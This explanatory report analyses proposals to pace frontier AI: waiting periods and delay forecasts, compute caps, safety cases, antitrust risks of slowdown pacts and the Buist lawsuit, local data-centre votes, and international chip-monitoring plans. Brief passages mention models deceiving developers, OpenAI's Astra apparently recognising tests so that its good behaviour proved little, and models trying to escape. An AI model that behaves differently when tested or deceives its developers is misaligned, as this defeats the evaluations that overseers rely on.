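While model A waits, researchers use the old model for two months and complete two of the six months' work on model B. They then use model A to finish the other four months' work in two. Model B therefore takes four months instead of three, so a two-month wait delays it by one month. The delays accumulate from model to model, and by model D the total delay is longer than a single wait.

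If each model made research only 25% faster, the same wait would delay model B by just 12 days. That makes the rule attractive when little is known, because it causes little delay if AI turns out not to speed up research much.

Forecasters have estimated the effects with much more elaborate models. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives results from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) describes the authors' own tests on that group's model of how fast AI might improve.

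| Measure | Who made the estimate | What it would delay | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | AI Futures Project | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait | AI Futures Project | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | AI Futures Project | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 37 days |
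| 60–90-day wait | AI Futures Project | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60–90-day wait | AI Futures Project | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
| 60-day wait | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 126 days |

Most of the differences come from the choice of milestone. Superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would normally come after the automation of research, so the delays have longer to build up. The AI Futures Project also assumed that the 60–90-day rule would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. A law that covered only major new models would probably delay progress less. The 14-day results are based on the wait continuing throughout the period of rapid progress, although Anthropic has so far called it an experiment.

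The two sets of estimates agree fairly well, but they rely on the same underlying model, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. Lifland also stresses that the figures for the longer wait are the middle of a very wide range.

In the forecasts, the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities so little because it happens once and Anthropic's other research continues. When pretraining starts in January, it can use whatever the researchers have learned by then. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei agrees that this will make up for some of the lost time but "by no means all of it". Lifland thinks the estimate of 2–3 days is slightly too low. The estimate also measures only when dangerous capabilities arrive, so it leaves out the benefit of making the next model harder to steal.

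None of these measures comes close to the extra year or two that Amodei wanted in September. In Gould and Bostock's results, a 14-day wait produces about 2.6 days of delay per day of waiting, and a 60-day wait produces about 2.1. Even if the rate fell no further, a one-year delay would require a wait of nearly six months. The AI Futures Project has discussed a much stronger rule, under which only models trained at least nine months earlier could help with AI research.

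Still, total delay is a poor measure of what people might learn from a wait. Two weeks of testing could reveal that a new model is deceiving its developers before it can influence its successor. The benefit depends on whether the tests are good enough and whether the company has to act on the results.

### Limiting computing power, or demanding proof

Lifland supports waiting periods but puts more emphasis on capping research compute. A cap would limit the computing power a company may use for AI research, including experiments and the AI models that help run them, but not the computing power it uses to serve customers. Officials could apply the cap without judging whether a particular model was safe, but they would have to decide which computing counts as research. That is difficult when a company uses the same chips for research and for serving customers. Researchers would also look for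 ways to do more research with the computing power they were allowed.

A cap on computing power might delay AI development less than expected. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so by the same reasoning, halving a laboratory's computing power would set it back only about three months.

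A cap could help newcomers if it were set above what a start-up can afford, because it would then hold back the leaders but not the start-up. A waiting period also tends to favour newcomers, since it applies only to models that advance the frontier. Risk assessments and embedded evaluators are more likely to favour large companies, because much of the cost of these measures is fixed.

The other option is to halt training until the developer has made a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable. Makers of aircraft and nuclear plants already write them. OpenAI said in September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, but it called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". Amodei's principle that safety should match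 capability is similar, with officials as the judges.

This approach most resembles drug approval. The length of the halt depends on the evidence, so it could be very short for a well-understood model and last years for an alarming one. A waiting period, by contrast, ends on schedule whatever the tests find, unless a regulator extends it.

Nobody yet knows how to make a convincing safety case for a frontier model. Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that in about half of the tests of OpenAI's Astra, the model could tell that it was being tested, so its good behaviour proved little. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't say whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A strict regulator would have stopped Astra, perhaps for a long time, while a lenient one would have accepted a weak argument. Lifland expects such disputes whenever officials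 can block a model, but he would still rather give them that power than leave the decision to the companies.

For now, a waiting period and a compute cap have an advantage because officials could enforce them without first deciding what counts as safe. Both measures could also run alongside a requirement for safety cases while people learn how to write and judge those cases.

### Too slow for some, too fast for others

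Slowing down postpones benefits as well as dangers. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5–10 years, and writes that his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. A slowdown that delayed new treatments by even four months would put many people in the same position. Rodriguez replies that people could keep using today's models, which have many unexplored uses. *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, by Fist and Khan of the think tank Institute for Progress, suggests preparing now in ways that will have few downsides if the danger proves exaggerated.

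Another common objection is that China would catch up. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese models are about seven months behind American ones, and it estimates that they would be 13–14 months behind if Chinese developers couldn't learn from American models. A four-month American delay would probably shrink the lead by less than four months, because Chinese developers would have less to copy. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on computing power or automated research would shrink America's lead but probably not eliminate it.

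Amodei answers that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and that it can hold China back in other ways, especially by restricting exports of advanced chips. But he also thinks the United States is rarely more than 6–12 months ahead. A two-year slowdown would therefore probably require an agreement with China.

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objects to the power Amodei would give officials. Freedom Bunker quotes his complaint that Amodei writes a lot in the essay about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the regulator. Le Pogam also expects the leading companies to write the rules and "close the club behind them". The worry about the regulator is reasonable after the events of June, and a defined procedure would only partly address it. A regulator that could extend a waiting period without limit could hold back one company for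 years, so a law would need to specify what evidence justifies an extension and allow a court to review the decision.

Others consider the proposals far too weak. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares Anthropic to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. He calculates that if six generations of models remain before humans lose control, six 14-day waits would delay that loss by 84 days. This estimate is deliberately generous, because it assumes that all progress stops during each wait. Gould and Bostock estimate a delay less than half as long.

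The AI Futures Project thinks making the risk from AI very small would take many years of slower progress. It wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, while governments negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed, it would have America resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China. Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI models on human feedback, has also called for a pause until alignment and security are much better.

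Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are too great to give up, and that companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. thezvi replies that Amodei never explains why he is confident that powerful AI can be built safely, or how Anthropic would find out in time if it was wrong. The September essay does describe research that the extra time would allow, but this plan isn't evidence that the research will succeed.

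Häggström also asks why Anthropic doesn't adopt the 60–90-day wait now, on its own. He thinks a company that might destroy the world has a duty to delay doing so, whatever anyone else does. The blogger Scott Alexander disagrees with campaigns for companies to stop unilaterally. According to thezvi's summary in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, he thinks a worldwide pause would be best but is unlikely, and that without one the world will be safer with careful companies still at the frontier.

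A company that slows down alone can delay the frontier only by about as long as its lead over competitors. If a competitor is two months behind, a company that stops for a year delays the frontier by roughly two months and then loses its influence over it. Since 2025, OpenAI's rules have allowed it to relax its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. A shared limit would remove that excuse, but Amodei acknowledges that some forms of co-ordination between companies are "legally challenging" and would need the government's support.

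## Agreements between rivals to slow down: safety cooperation or cartel

If AI companies agreed to slow down together, each would promise its competitors not to improve its products too quickly. American courts have struck down agreements of that general kind for more than a century, mainly because customers ended up paying more or getting less. Four people who pay for AI services are already suing over the slowdown that Amodei proposed in September 2026.

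### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which Congress passed in 1890, bans "every" contract or conspiracy that restrains trade. Taken literally, it would ban most business contracts, since nearly every contract restricts what somebody may do. Courts therefore read it as banning only unreasonable restraints, and they have two ways of identifying them.

Some agreements between competitors are illegal in themselves, or "per se". The law firm Holland & Knight lists price fixing, bid rigging, dividing up a market and limiting output as examples. A plaintiff only has to prove that the competitors made such an agreement, and the judge will not consider their reasons.

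Courts weigh other agreements case by case under the "rule of reason", comparing the harm to competition with any benefits to it. In an English case from 1711, the seller of a bakery had promised not to compete with the buyer. The court enforced the promise because it applied only locally and for a limited time. Without such promises, buyers would pay less for a business, since the seller could open another one next door.

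A pacing pact resembles a limit on output. An oil cartel holds back barrels, and AI companies would hold back new models or inputs such as computing power for training. But the companies would not be fixing prices or rationing access to existing models. Judges usually reserve the per se rule for practices they know well, so the companies would have a fair argument for case-by-case treatment. That argument is weaker if the pact only slows everyone down. Holland & Knight think a safety justification would be unlikely to save a pact that a court saw that way.

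### The engineers who said competition was dangerous

Even case-by-case treatment might not help the companies much, because of the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had 69,000 members, and its code of ethics forbade them to quote a price until the client had chosen an engineer, so clients couldn't compare prices. When the government sued in 1972, the society argued that engineers who had to compete on price would do cheaper, worse work and endanger the public.

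The trial court struck down the ban without deciding whether competition had made any structure less safe, and the Supreme Court agreed that it did not have to. Under the rule of reason, a judge asks whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition, so a defence that competition is harmful cannot succeed. The Court called the society's argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It also refused to make an exception for work that affects public safety.

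AI companies that defended a pacing pact by saying competition forces them to move too fast would be making almost the same argument as the engineers. Strong evidence of danger would not save that argument, since the engineers lost without anyone examining their evidence. The companies could point out that the engineers' ban covered both simple and complicated projects, while a pact could be limited to the most dangerous models. They could also argue that joint safety work helps the market grow by making AI products more trustworthy. That might justify shared testing, but it is harder to see how it would justify a shared limit on the pace of development.

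The ruling is sensibly meant to stop companies from deciding for themselves when the public would be better off without competition. Congress can make that decision instead. But if it does nothing, companies that sincerely want to slow down together have no legally safe way to do it.

### The request for an exemption

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", though it would not have to take part in them. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that, by October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption covering a co-ordinated slowdown.

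Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), told an audience in Washington on 15 September that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that he was giving a personal opinion. He thought AI companies were asking for barriers to entry that would protect them from challengers.

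Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more welcoming. He said that anyone at a frontier laboratory with a concern "would get a meeting", and the department is reportedly considering new guidance. Two enforcers from the Biden administration also saw no need for an exemption. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC, argued that existing laws cover dangerous and defective products. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division, said that the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety, and that companies don't need to co-ordinate to make their products safe.

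OpenAI partly agrees with them. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said it had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and needed no waiver for that. Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) rejected an exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have often used safety as a pretext for standards that restrict competition.

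Much of this disagreement comes from people talking about different things. Khan, Kanter and Lehane are probably right that companies can discuss safety under existing law, but the *Professional Engineers* ruling suggests that an agreement on pace would need an exemption. Kanter's point that each company can make its own products safe doesn't address Amodei's main worry that a company will cut corners if it expects its competitors to. Khan's answer relies largely on laws that apply after harm, so it is subject to the judgment-proof problem.

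Guidance would protect companies less than an exemption would. A company can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business-review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan. The letter does not stop customers or state governments from suing, though Mondaq notes that a court may find such guidance persuasive. Unwritten approval protects companies even less. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about their scheme to support petrol prices. The Supreme Court held that official approval was no defence unless it came through the procedure Congress had laid down.

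### Sharing safety information and agreeing on pace

The Justice Department and the FTC addressed a similar question in 2014, when they announced that companies could generally share technical information about cybersecurity threats, such as the signature of an attack, without raising antitrust concerns. This information helps competitors defend themselves but reveals little about their prices, costs or plans.

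Many discussions about AI safety would fit that description, while others come much closer to co-ordinating business decisions:

| Activity | Example | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing threats | Telling competitors about a trick that defeats several models' safeguards | Low |
| Joint safety research | Developing a test for models that try to escape | Usually low, if each company still sets its own timetable |
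| Common safety standards | Agreeing that a model with certain hacking skills must pass certain tests before release | Moderate, and higher if outsiders cannot meet the standard or help write it |
| Sharing plans | Telling competitors when the next training run will start | High |
| Agreeing on pace | Promising not to start that run before a certain date | Highest |

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some protection by requiring courts to use the rule of reason and by limiting damages to the actual loss if the companies have notified the government. But it generally doesn't protect an agreement that restricts the research each company does by itself, as a pacing pact would.

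Common standards are the hardest to classify. A shared test slows a developer down if its model fails and takes three months to fix. A court would probably accept that delay more readily if the test measured a real danger and a company could proceed as soon as its model passed. A fixed three-month delay for every company, regardless of test results, would look much more like a limit on output. Embedded evaluators are less of a problem because each company can admit them without making an agreement with its competitors.

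### *Buist v. Anthropic*

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They want to represent other paying subscribers across the country. They are asking for an injunction and three times their losses, according to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*.

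The plaintiffs rely on executives' public statements, with no leaked emails or secret witnesses, and argue that the companies made the agreement in the open. They say Amodei's essay was the offer, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind accepted it the same day. They also cite the open letter that AI employees signed in July, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

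The plaintiffs are using Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence against the companies. They argue that he asked for one because he knew the plan was legally risky, and that OpenAI went ahead knowing nobody had granted the waiver. Two days after the essay, Altman wrote that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or new legislation. If such requests help plaintiffs win, companies will have a reason to keep quiet about legal doubts that officials ought to hear.

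The plaintiffs oppose a private agreement between the companies to slow down. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes their argument that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", which is close to the ruling against the engineers. The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety concerns are fake, and they accept that each company may slow down by itself. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they also don't object to companies asking for regulation or for an exemption.

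Proving that an agreement existed may be harder. American law generally protects companies that lobby the government together, even for rules that would reduce competition, and executives who praise a proposal have not necessarily promised to carry it out. Altman's full remark was about starting to give the public confidence in safety, and he did not name a date or a limit. OpenAI and Anthropic have since delayed some training, but each described the delay as its own decision, and similar behaviour alone does not prove an agreement.

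The plaintiffs must also show that they lost something. Suppose that 20 million subscribers each pay $240 a year and that a slowdown makes the service worth 5% less to them. They would lose $240 million a year, which a court would triple to $720 million in damages. To prove the 5%, the plaintiffs would have to show how good the models would have been without the slowdown. Hardly any loss could have built up in the six days before they sued, so for now the request for an injunction matters more than the damages.

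The case is at an early stage. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other companies and invoke arbitration, and the plaintiffs opposed both in October (Koenig, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*, 2026). A judge has refused to let it split off (Mathur-Ashton, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, 16 November 2026). That ruling did not settle whether the companies had an agreement or whether one would be illegal.

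The same companies also face the opposite complaint. On 12 November, non-profit groups sued them and Meta in a California state court to freeze the development of advanced AI, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development* (Atkins, 2026). The companies could in principle lose both cases, because one court could forbid them to make agreements with each other while a different court orders each of them to stop development.

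### The case that pacing would create a cartel

A slowdown most benefits whoever is ahead when it starts. Political scientist David Karpf thinks Amodei is sincere but points out that Anthropic is winning the AI race. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf argues that Amodei's proposals would all benefit his own company, partly because it already follows the practices it wants the government to require of others.

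A pact to slow down could also save the leading companies a great deal of money. They spend heavily on training because any company that stopped would fall behind. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that a pact would let them all cut this spending without fear that a more ambitious competitor would overtake them. The companies' losses would shrink, while customers would get slower progress.

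Cartels often collapse because members cheat, so members need a way to watch one another. The American Conservative compares embedded evaluators to the published railway rates of the nineteenth century, which made it harder for a railway to undercut the others with secret discounts. Evaluators who check that no AI company is training too fast could similarly make it harder for companies to cheat on an agreement to slow down.

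New companies would have to pay for evaluations and paperwork before they had much revenue. Developers of open-weight models might be unable to comply with a rule that required them to control a model after release, and users would then lose a useful alternative. Hugging Face staff used the open model GLM to analyse an attack by OpenAI's agents, reportedly because Claude's safeguards got in the way. Aidan Gomez, who co-founded the smaller AI company Cohere, objects to letting a few companies write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes a similar complaint from the state newspaper China Daily, which described a club that had drafted its membership rules before announcing the guest list.

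The evaluators may not be independent enough to prevent any of this. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but The American Conservative reports that it gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. The magazine also reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. That is a small share of Accenture's revenue, but the people who run the contract would still want to keep it. Karpf adds that evaluators who work beside AI company staff and earn a fifth as much will eventually apply for jobs at the company.

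The companies could sincerely believe their safety warnings and still prefer the safety measures that protect their business.

### What the companies can reply

The main reply is that a company that slows down alone will achieve little. This is a real problem, but members of a price-fixing cartel face it too, since none of them can raise prices alone. The difference is that cement makers who agree to raise prices benefit only themselves, while AI companies that avoid a disaster by slowing down would also benefit people who never bought their products. Antitrust judges cannot give much weight to this benefit to outsiders, but legislators can.

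A private pact among today's leaders would also make a poor cartel. If the four companies slowed down and everyone else carried on, competitors would catch up and customers could switch to them. A cartel would also need to hold back the followers. The most useful question about any pacing rule is therefore how it treats companies that are behind. A rule that binds only the most capable models would restrain the leaders first, which is the opposite of what a cartel would want.

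Anthropic's decision to delay its next training run without waiting for its competitors is some evidence of sincerity, because a company that only wanted a cartel would wait for the others. It is modest evidence, since the delay will probably set the company back very little. Amodei also wants binding law, which would take the decision away from the companies, although they might still influence the regulator.

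### A 60-day wait for the leader

The effect on competition depends heavily on who has to wait. Suppose a leader is six months ahead of its nearest competitor, the follower. Each new model normally takes six months to build. Each model doubles the speed of research, but the next one is twice as hard to build, so the interval stays at six months.

Now suppose a law makes the leader wait 60 days before using a new model for AI research. As in the earlier example, a two-month wait delays progress by one month, so the leader takes seven months to build each model. The follower still takes six if it doesn't have to wait.

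| Model | Leader has it | Follower has it, if only the leader waits | Follower has it, if both wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Month 0 | Month 6 | Month 6 |
| B | Month 7 | Month 12 (5 months behind) | Month 13 (6 months behind) |
| C | Month 14 | Month 18 (4 months behind) | Month 20 (6 months behind) |
| D | Month 21 | Month 24 (3 months behind) | Month 27 (6 months behind) |
| E | Month 28 | Month 30 (2 months behind) | Month 34 (6 months behind) |
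| F | Month 35 | Month 36 (1 month behind) | Month 41 (6 months behind) |
| G | Month 42 | Month 42 (level) | Month 48 (6 months behind) |

If only the leader has to wait, its six-month lead disappears after six waits and three and a half years. If the follower has to wait too, the leader stays six months ahead indefinitely. Amodei's proposal would cover companies near the frontier as well as those at it, and a company six months behind might well count as near. Whether the rule narrows the lead could therefore depend on how the law defines "near".

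The result also depends on how much AI speeds up research. If each new model made research only 25% faster, each wait would set the leader back 12 days, and the follower would need 15 waits and about eight years to catch up. The follower could catch up sooner by learning from the leader's published models.

A shrinking lead is good for competition but may be bad for safety. A company that is six months ahead can stop for a month to fix a dangerous fault and still be in front, which is harder for a company that is level with its rival. Legislators could compromise by giving close followers a shorter wait. If the follower in this example waited 30 days, the lead would shrink by half a month with each model.

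### Designs that slow the leaders without protecting them

Duties could rise with capability, so that developers of weaker models would have few, while developers of the most capable ones would have to accept evaluators, waiting periods and possible limits on training. Unlike a revenue threshold, this would cover a small company with a dangerous model. But a challenger would face the heaviest duties just as it caught up with the leaders, who would already have the staff to handle them. A leader could also lobby for capability tests that its own models do well on, or keep its best model in-house if the duties began only at release. Raising duties in small steps, starting at training, would leave less room for these tactics.

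If the government sets the pace, competitors don't have to agree on anything, which removes most of the antitrust problem. But the limit can still favor the leader, depending on its design. Suppose the leader has a million chips for research and a challenger has 100,000. If officials cut everyone's computing by 20%, the leader keeps its tenfold advantage. If they cap every company at 500,000 chips, the advantage falls to fivefold and the challenger can keep growing. The leader would argue for the percentage cut, and it would have better access to the officials. Publishing drafts and records of meetings would help outsiders object in time.

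**Open access to approved evaluators.** If companies need an evaluator's approval to proceed, a shortage of evaluators becomes a barrier to entry. Leading companies could book most of the qualified staff on long contracts or hire them. A newcomer with an unusual model might also wait longer, as first-time applicants do at the FDA. A public body could reserve some evaluators' time for small companies, set a deadline for each evaluation, and pay the evaluators from a common fund.

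**Expiry dates.** A rule could lapse after two years unless Congress renewed it, so that a mistaken slowdown would not become permanent by neglect. But Congress might keep renewing the rule, as it has the nuclear liability cap, and established companies can afford to lobby each time. They could also store up research while the rule applied and use it all on the day it ended, undoing the slowdown. Relaxing the rule gradually would be safer than ending it all at once.

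The FTC or the Justice Department could review competition each year and report how far ahead the leaders are, how many new companies have approached the frontier, and how prices have changed. If the lead widened, the regulator would have to justify or change the rule. The leading companies would supply most of the data, and could attribute their growing lead to better products or the cost of chips. As with European privacy law, it would be hard to separate the effect of the rule from other changes. Officials could also use the review to punish a company they disliked, so an independent agency would be a better reviewer than one whose leaders the president can fire at will.

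A law that makes only the leading company wait answers the cartel argument most directly, because it removes the advantage a cartel would protect. But the regulator would still need a reliable way to tell which company is ahead. A company could hide its position from the regulator and its competitors by keeping its best models secret, so embedded evaluators would need access to models that nobody outside the company has used.

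## Limiting computing power: local votes on data centres and international agreements

AI companies can hide their plans, research and even finished models from one another, but they would struggle to hide the chips. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes how few firms can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips. Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML can build. Two or three firms dominate the special memory the chips need. A government with power over any of these firms can slow down everyone who depends on it, although China is building its own supply chain.

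Large data centres are hard to conceal because they cover a lot of land, draw as much electricity as a city and need permits. In the United States, a small town can often refuse the permit, so residents who have no say over a company's training methods may decide where it can train its models.

### What the towns voted on

On 3 November 2026, American voters decided 41 local measures on data centres in 10 states, according to a CNBC count cited in The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. More than half were in Ohio. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects. Other trackers give slightly different totals because they include different measures.

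The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) notes that many of the measures were narrower than a ban. They included:

- limits on a site's electricity demand, typically 25 megawatts
- pauses of, for example, 180 days while officials write new rules
- a requirement that voters approve large projects

At least six places went further and banned new data centres altogether. One of the strictest measures, in Kansas, bans data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. The ban lasts ten years, and only another public vote can reverse it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026).

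Voters were mostly worried about electricity bills, water and air pollution, and they wanted a say in what companies build nearby. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that citizens, rather than officials, started more than half of the measures. In Joliet, Illinois, where Black and Latino residents have long fought pollution from warehouses and lorries, nearly 80% voted for restrictions. In an October poll quoted in Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026), 55% of Ohio adults opposed data centres in their communities, with little difference between cities, suburbs and farming areas.

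These votes are a form of stakeholder review, and where a project now needs voter approval, the affected people have the kind of veto that Collingridge wanted. This veto suits local harms, because the people who would live with the noise and the bills make the decision. It is much less suited to the dangers of frontier AI. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon is just as dangerous wherever its developer trains it, and a limit on megawatts applies equally to a site that trains such a model and one that stores family photographs.

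### Whether refusing sites slows AI

Local refusals have so far had little effect on total data centre capacity. American communities had adopted more than 300 local bans, but these had delayed only three projects, with a combined demand of 2.3 gigawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections*. That is about 6% of the 38 gigawatts the industry expects to bring into service by 2027. The count of delayed projects leaves out those that companies never proposed because they expected a refusal, and it predates most of the effects of the November votes.

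Companies can build elsewhere, and analysts quoted by The Free Press Journal expect them to. Towns without the money or organisation for a campaign may then get more of the pollution. A state-wide pause would be harder to avoid, particularly in Texas, which accounts for about a quarter of the American capacity due by 2030. The state's governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, has called for an immediate moratorium, though she would probably need the legislature's support. Developers could still build data centres abroad, where American regulators would have less control over what happens inside them.

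A 25-megawatt limit also allows serious AI work. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, such a site could run nearly 18,000 of them. At 400 trillion useful operations a second each, they could reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about 16 days, and the American states' threshold of 10²⁶ in just over five months. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are already looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts because their largest projects face delays.

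Owners of existing data centres may be the clearest winners. State law often protects projects that already have approval (grandfathering). The National Law Review expects existing sites to face less new competition and perhaps charge higher rents. If a shortage raised the price of renting a chip from $2 to $2.50 an hour, a start-up training a model at the EU's threshold would pay about $17.4 million instead of $13.9 million. A large company that owned its chips would pay nothing extra and could earn more by renting some out.

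Local votes are therefore a poor way to control the pace of development, though they work well for residents bargaining over electricity, water and money, which is what most of the campaigns were about.

### Two plans for an international limit

Slowing AI everywhere would take an agreement between governments. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped and nobody enforced a limit elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

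The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A* in the summer of 2026. According to Semafor, a news site, under the plan the United States and China would agree to pause frontier research for a couple of years. AI would then advance under a shared limit that rose gradually. The stricter draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California would halt progress towards superintelligence until researchers could build it safely, which might take decades. Lifland would accept either plan.

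The details of Plan A below come mainly from Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a defence of the plan, and Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique. An H100 is an Nvidia chip that both plans' supporters use as a yardstick.

| | Plan A | Draft agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Factories, buyers and data centres register and accept inspections. Resale needs permission. | Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s must be in a declared, monitored building. |
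| Training | A common limit on computing power, and a public record of how large each training run is | A ban above 10²⁴ operations, and prior approval above 10²² |
| Research | Companies publish new methods, and the member countries decide which are too dangerous to use | A ban on research that would advance frontier AI |
| Open-weight models | No new ones from large companies after 2030 | Existing ones remain legal, but nobody may retrain them on a large scale |
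| Who is in charge | Each country regulates its own companies, and the others check | A council of the United States and China, with a technical agency beneath it |
| Answer to cheating | The United States or China can halt chips remotely | Sanctions first, then sabotage, seizure or military attack if necessary |

Under the draft agreement, countries would have 120 days to find their chips and list them in a register, which they would update every 90 days. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. Owners could keep their chips, whereas the Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put dangerous nuclear plants under international ownership.

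A register of chips does not show what they are being used for. The same 10,000 chips could run a hundred small projects or one dangerous one, so Asterisk's *How we can regulate AI* suggested requiring anyone with many chips to register large training runs in advance. The draft is stricter. Before starting a run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, a developer would have to show the technical agency its code and data. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be in the building and approve the run in writing.

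The limit on unmonitored chips fits the limits on training. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. A small unmonitored cluster could therefore reach the lower training limit, but reaching the upper one would be impractical.

Better training methods would soon undo this arrangement. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls to a third every year. At that rate, 16 chips that now take two years to train a 10²⁴-operation model could train an equally able one in 81 days two years from now, and in nine days four years from now. The draft therefore bans some research as well as large training runs, although Scher and colleagues say that banning research is normally a bad idea.

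The training limits are also very low. On the assumptions used earlier, training with 10²² operations costs about $14,000, and with 10²⁴ about $1.4 million. A university group with a $20,000 budget could need permission from two governments. Companies that had already trained much larger models could keep selling them, but nobody could train a new competitor at that scale. Few rules would protect incumbents more, although the open-weight models already in circulation would give customers some choice.

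Plan A tries to avoid this problem by spreading the technology. Companies would have to publish their methods, and smaller countries would receive a share of the computing power for joining. Plan A predicts that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, would each have at least a quarter of the leading company's computing power.

### What inspectors could check today

Intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with more than about 10,000 H100s from their buildings, power use and public records. Detection is uncertain at 1,000 chips and may be quite difficult below 100. Police and tax officials could use sales records to look for smaller groups of chips, but only if their own government wanted the chips found. Plan A, as summarised by Rodriguez and Cox, estimates that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that countries could declare.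 The first checking equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

Ordinary devices are a smaller obstacle to limiting computing power than they might appear. According to Astral Codex Ten, training one frontier model would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world, and the largest training run spread across many locations has reached only 0.1% of frontier scale.

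Inspectors would find it harder to tell what the chips were doing. With the methods of 2025, training a model required much faster connections between chips than running one did. Inspectors could therefore hinder training by replacing the cables with slower ones, while leaving the chips free to serve customers. They could also measure power use or rerun a sample of the work the owner had declared.

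Scher and colleagues thought it would be much harder to stop an existing model from doing forbidden AI research, because such research looks like ordinary use. In August 2025 they could reasonably say that models were not yet good enough for this to matter much. By September 2026, Amodei was saying AI was helping to build its own successors. Under an agreement signed now, inspectors would need to monitor what people use models for as well as what they train, and nobody has shown that inspectors can do this reliably.

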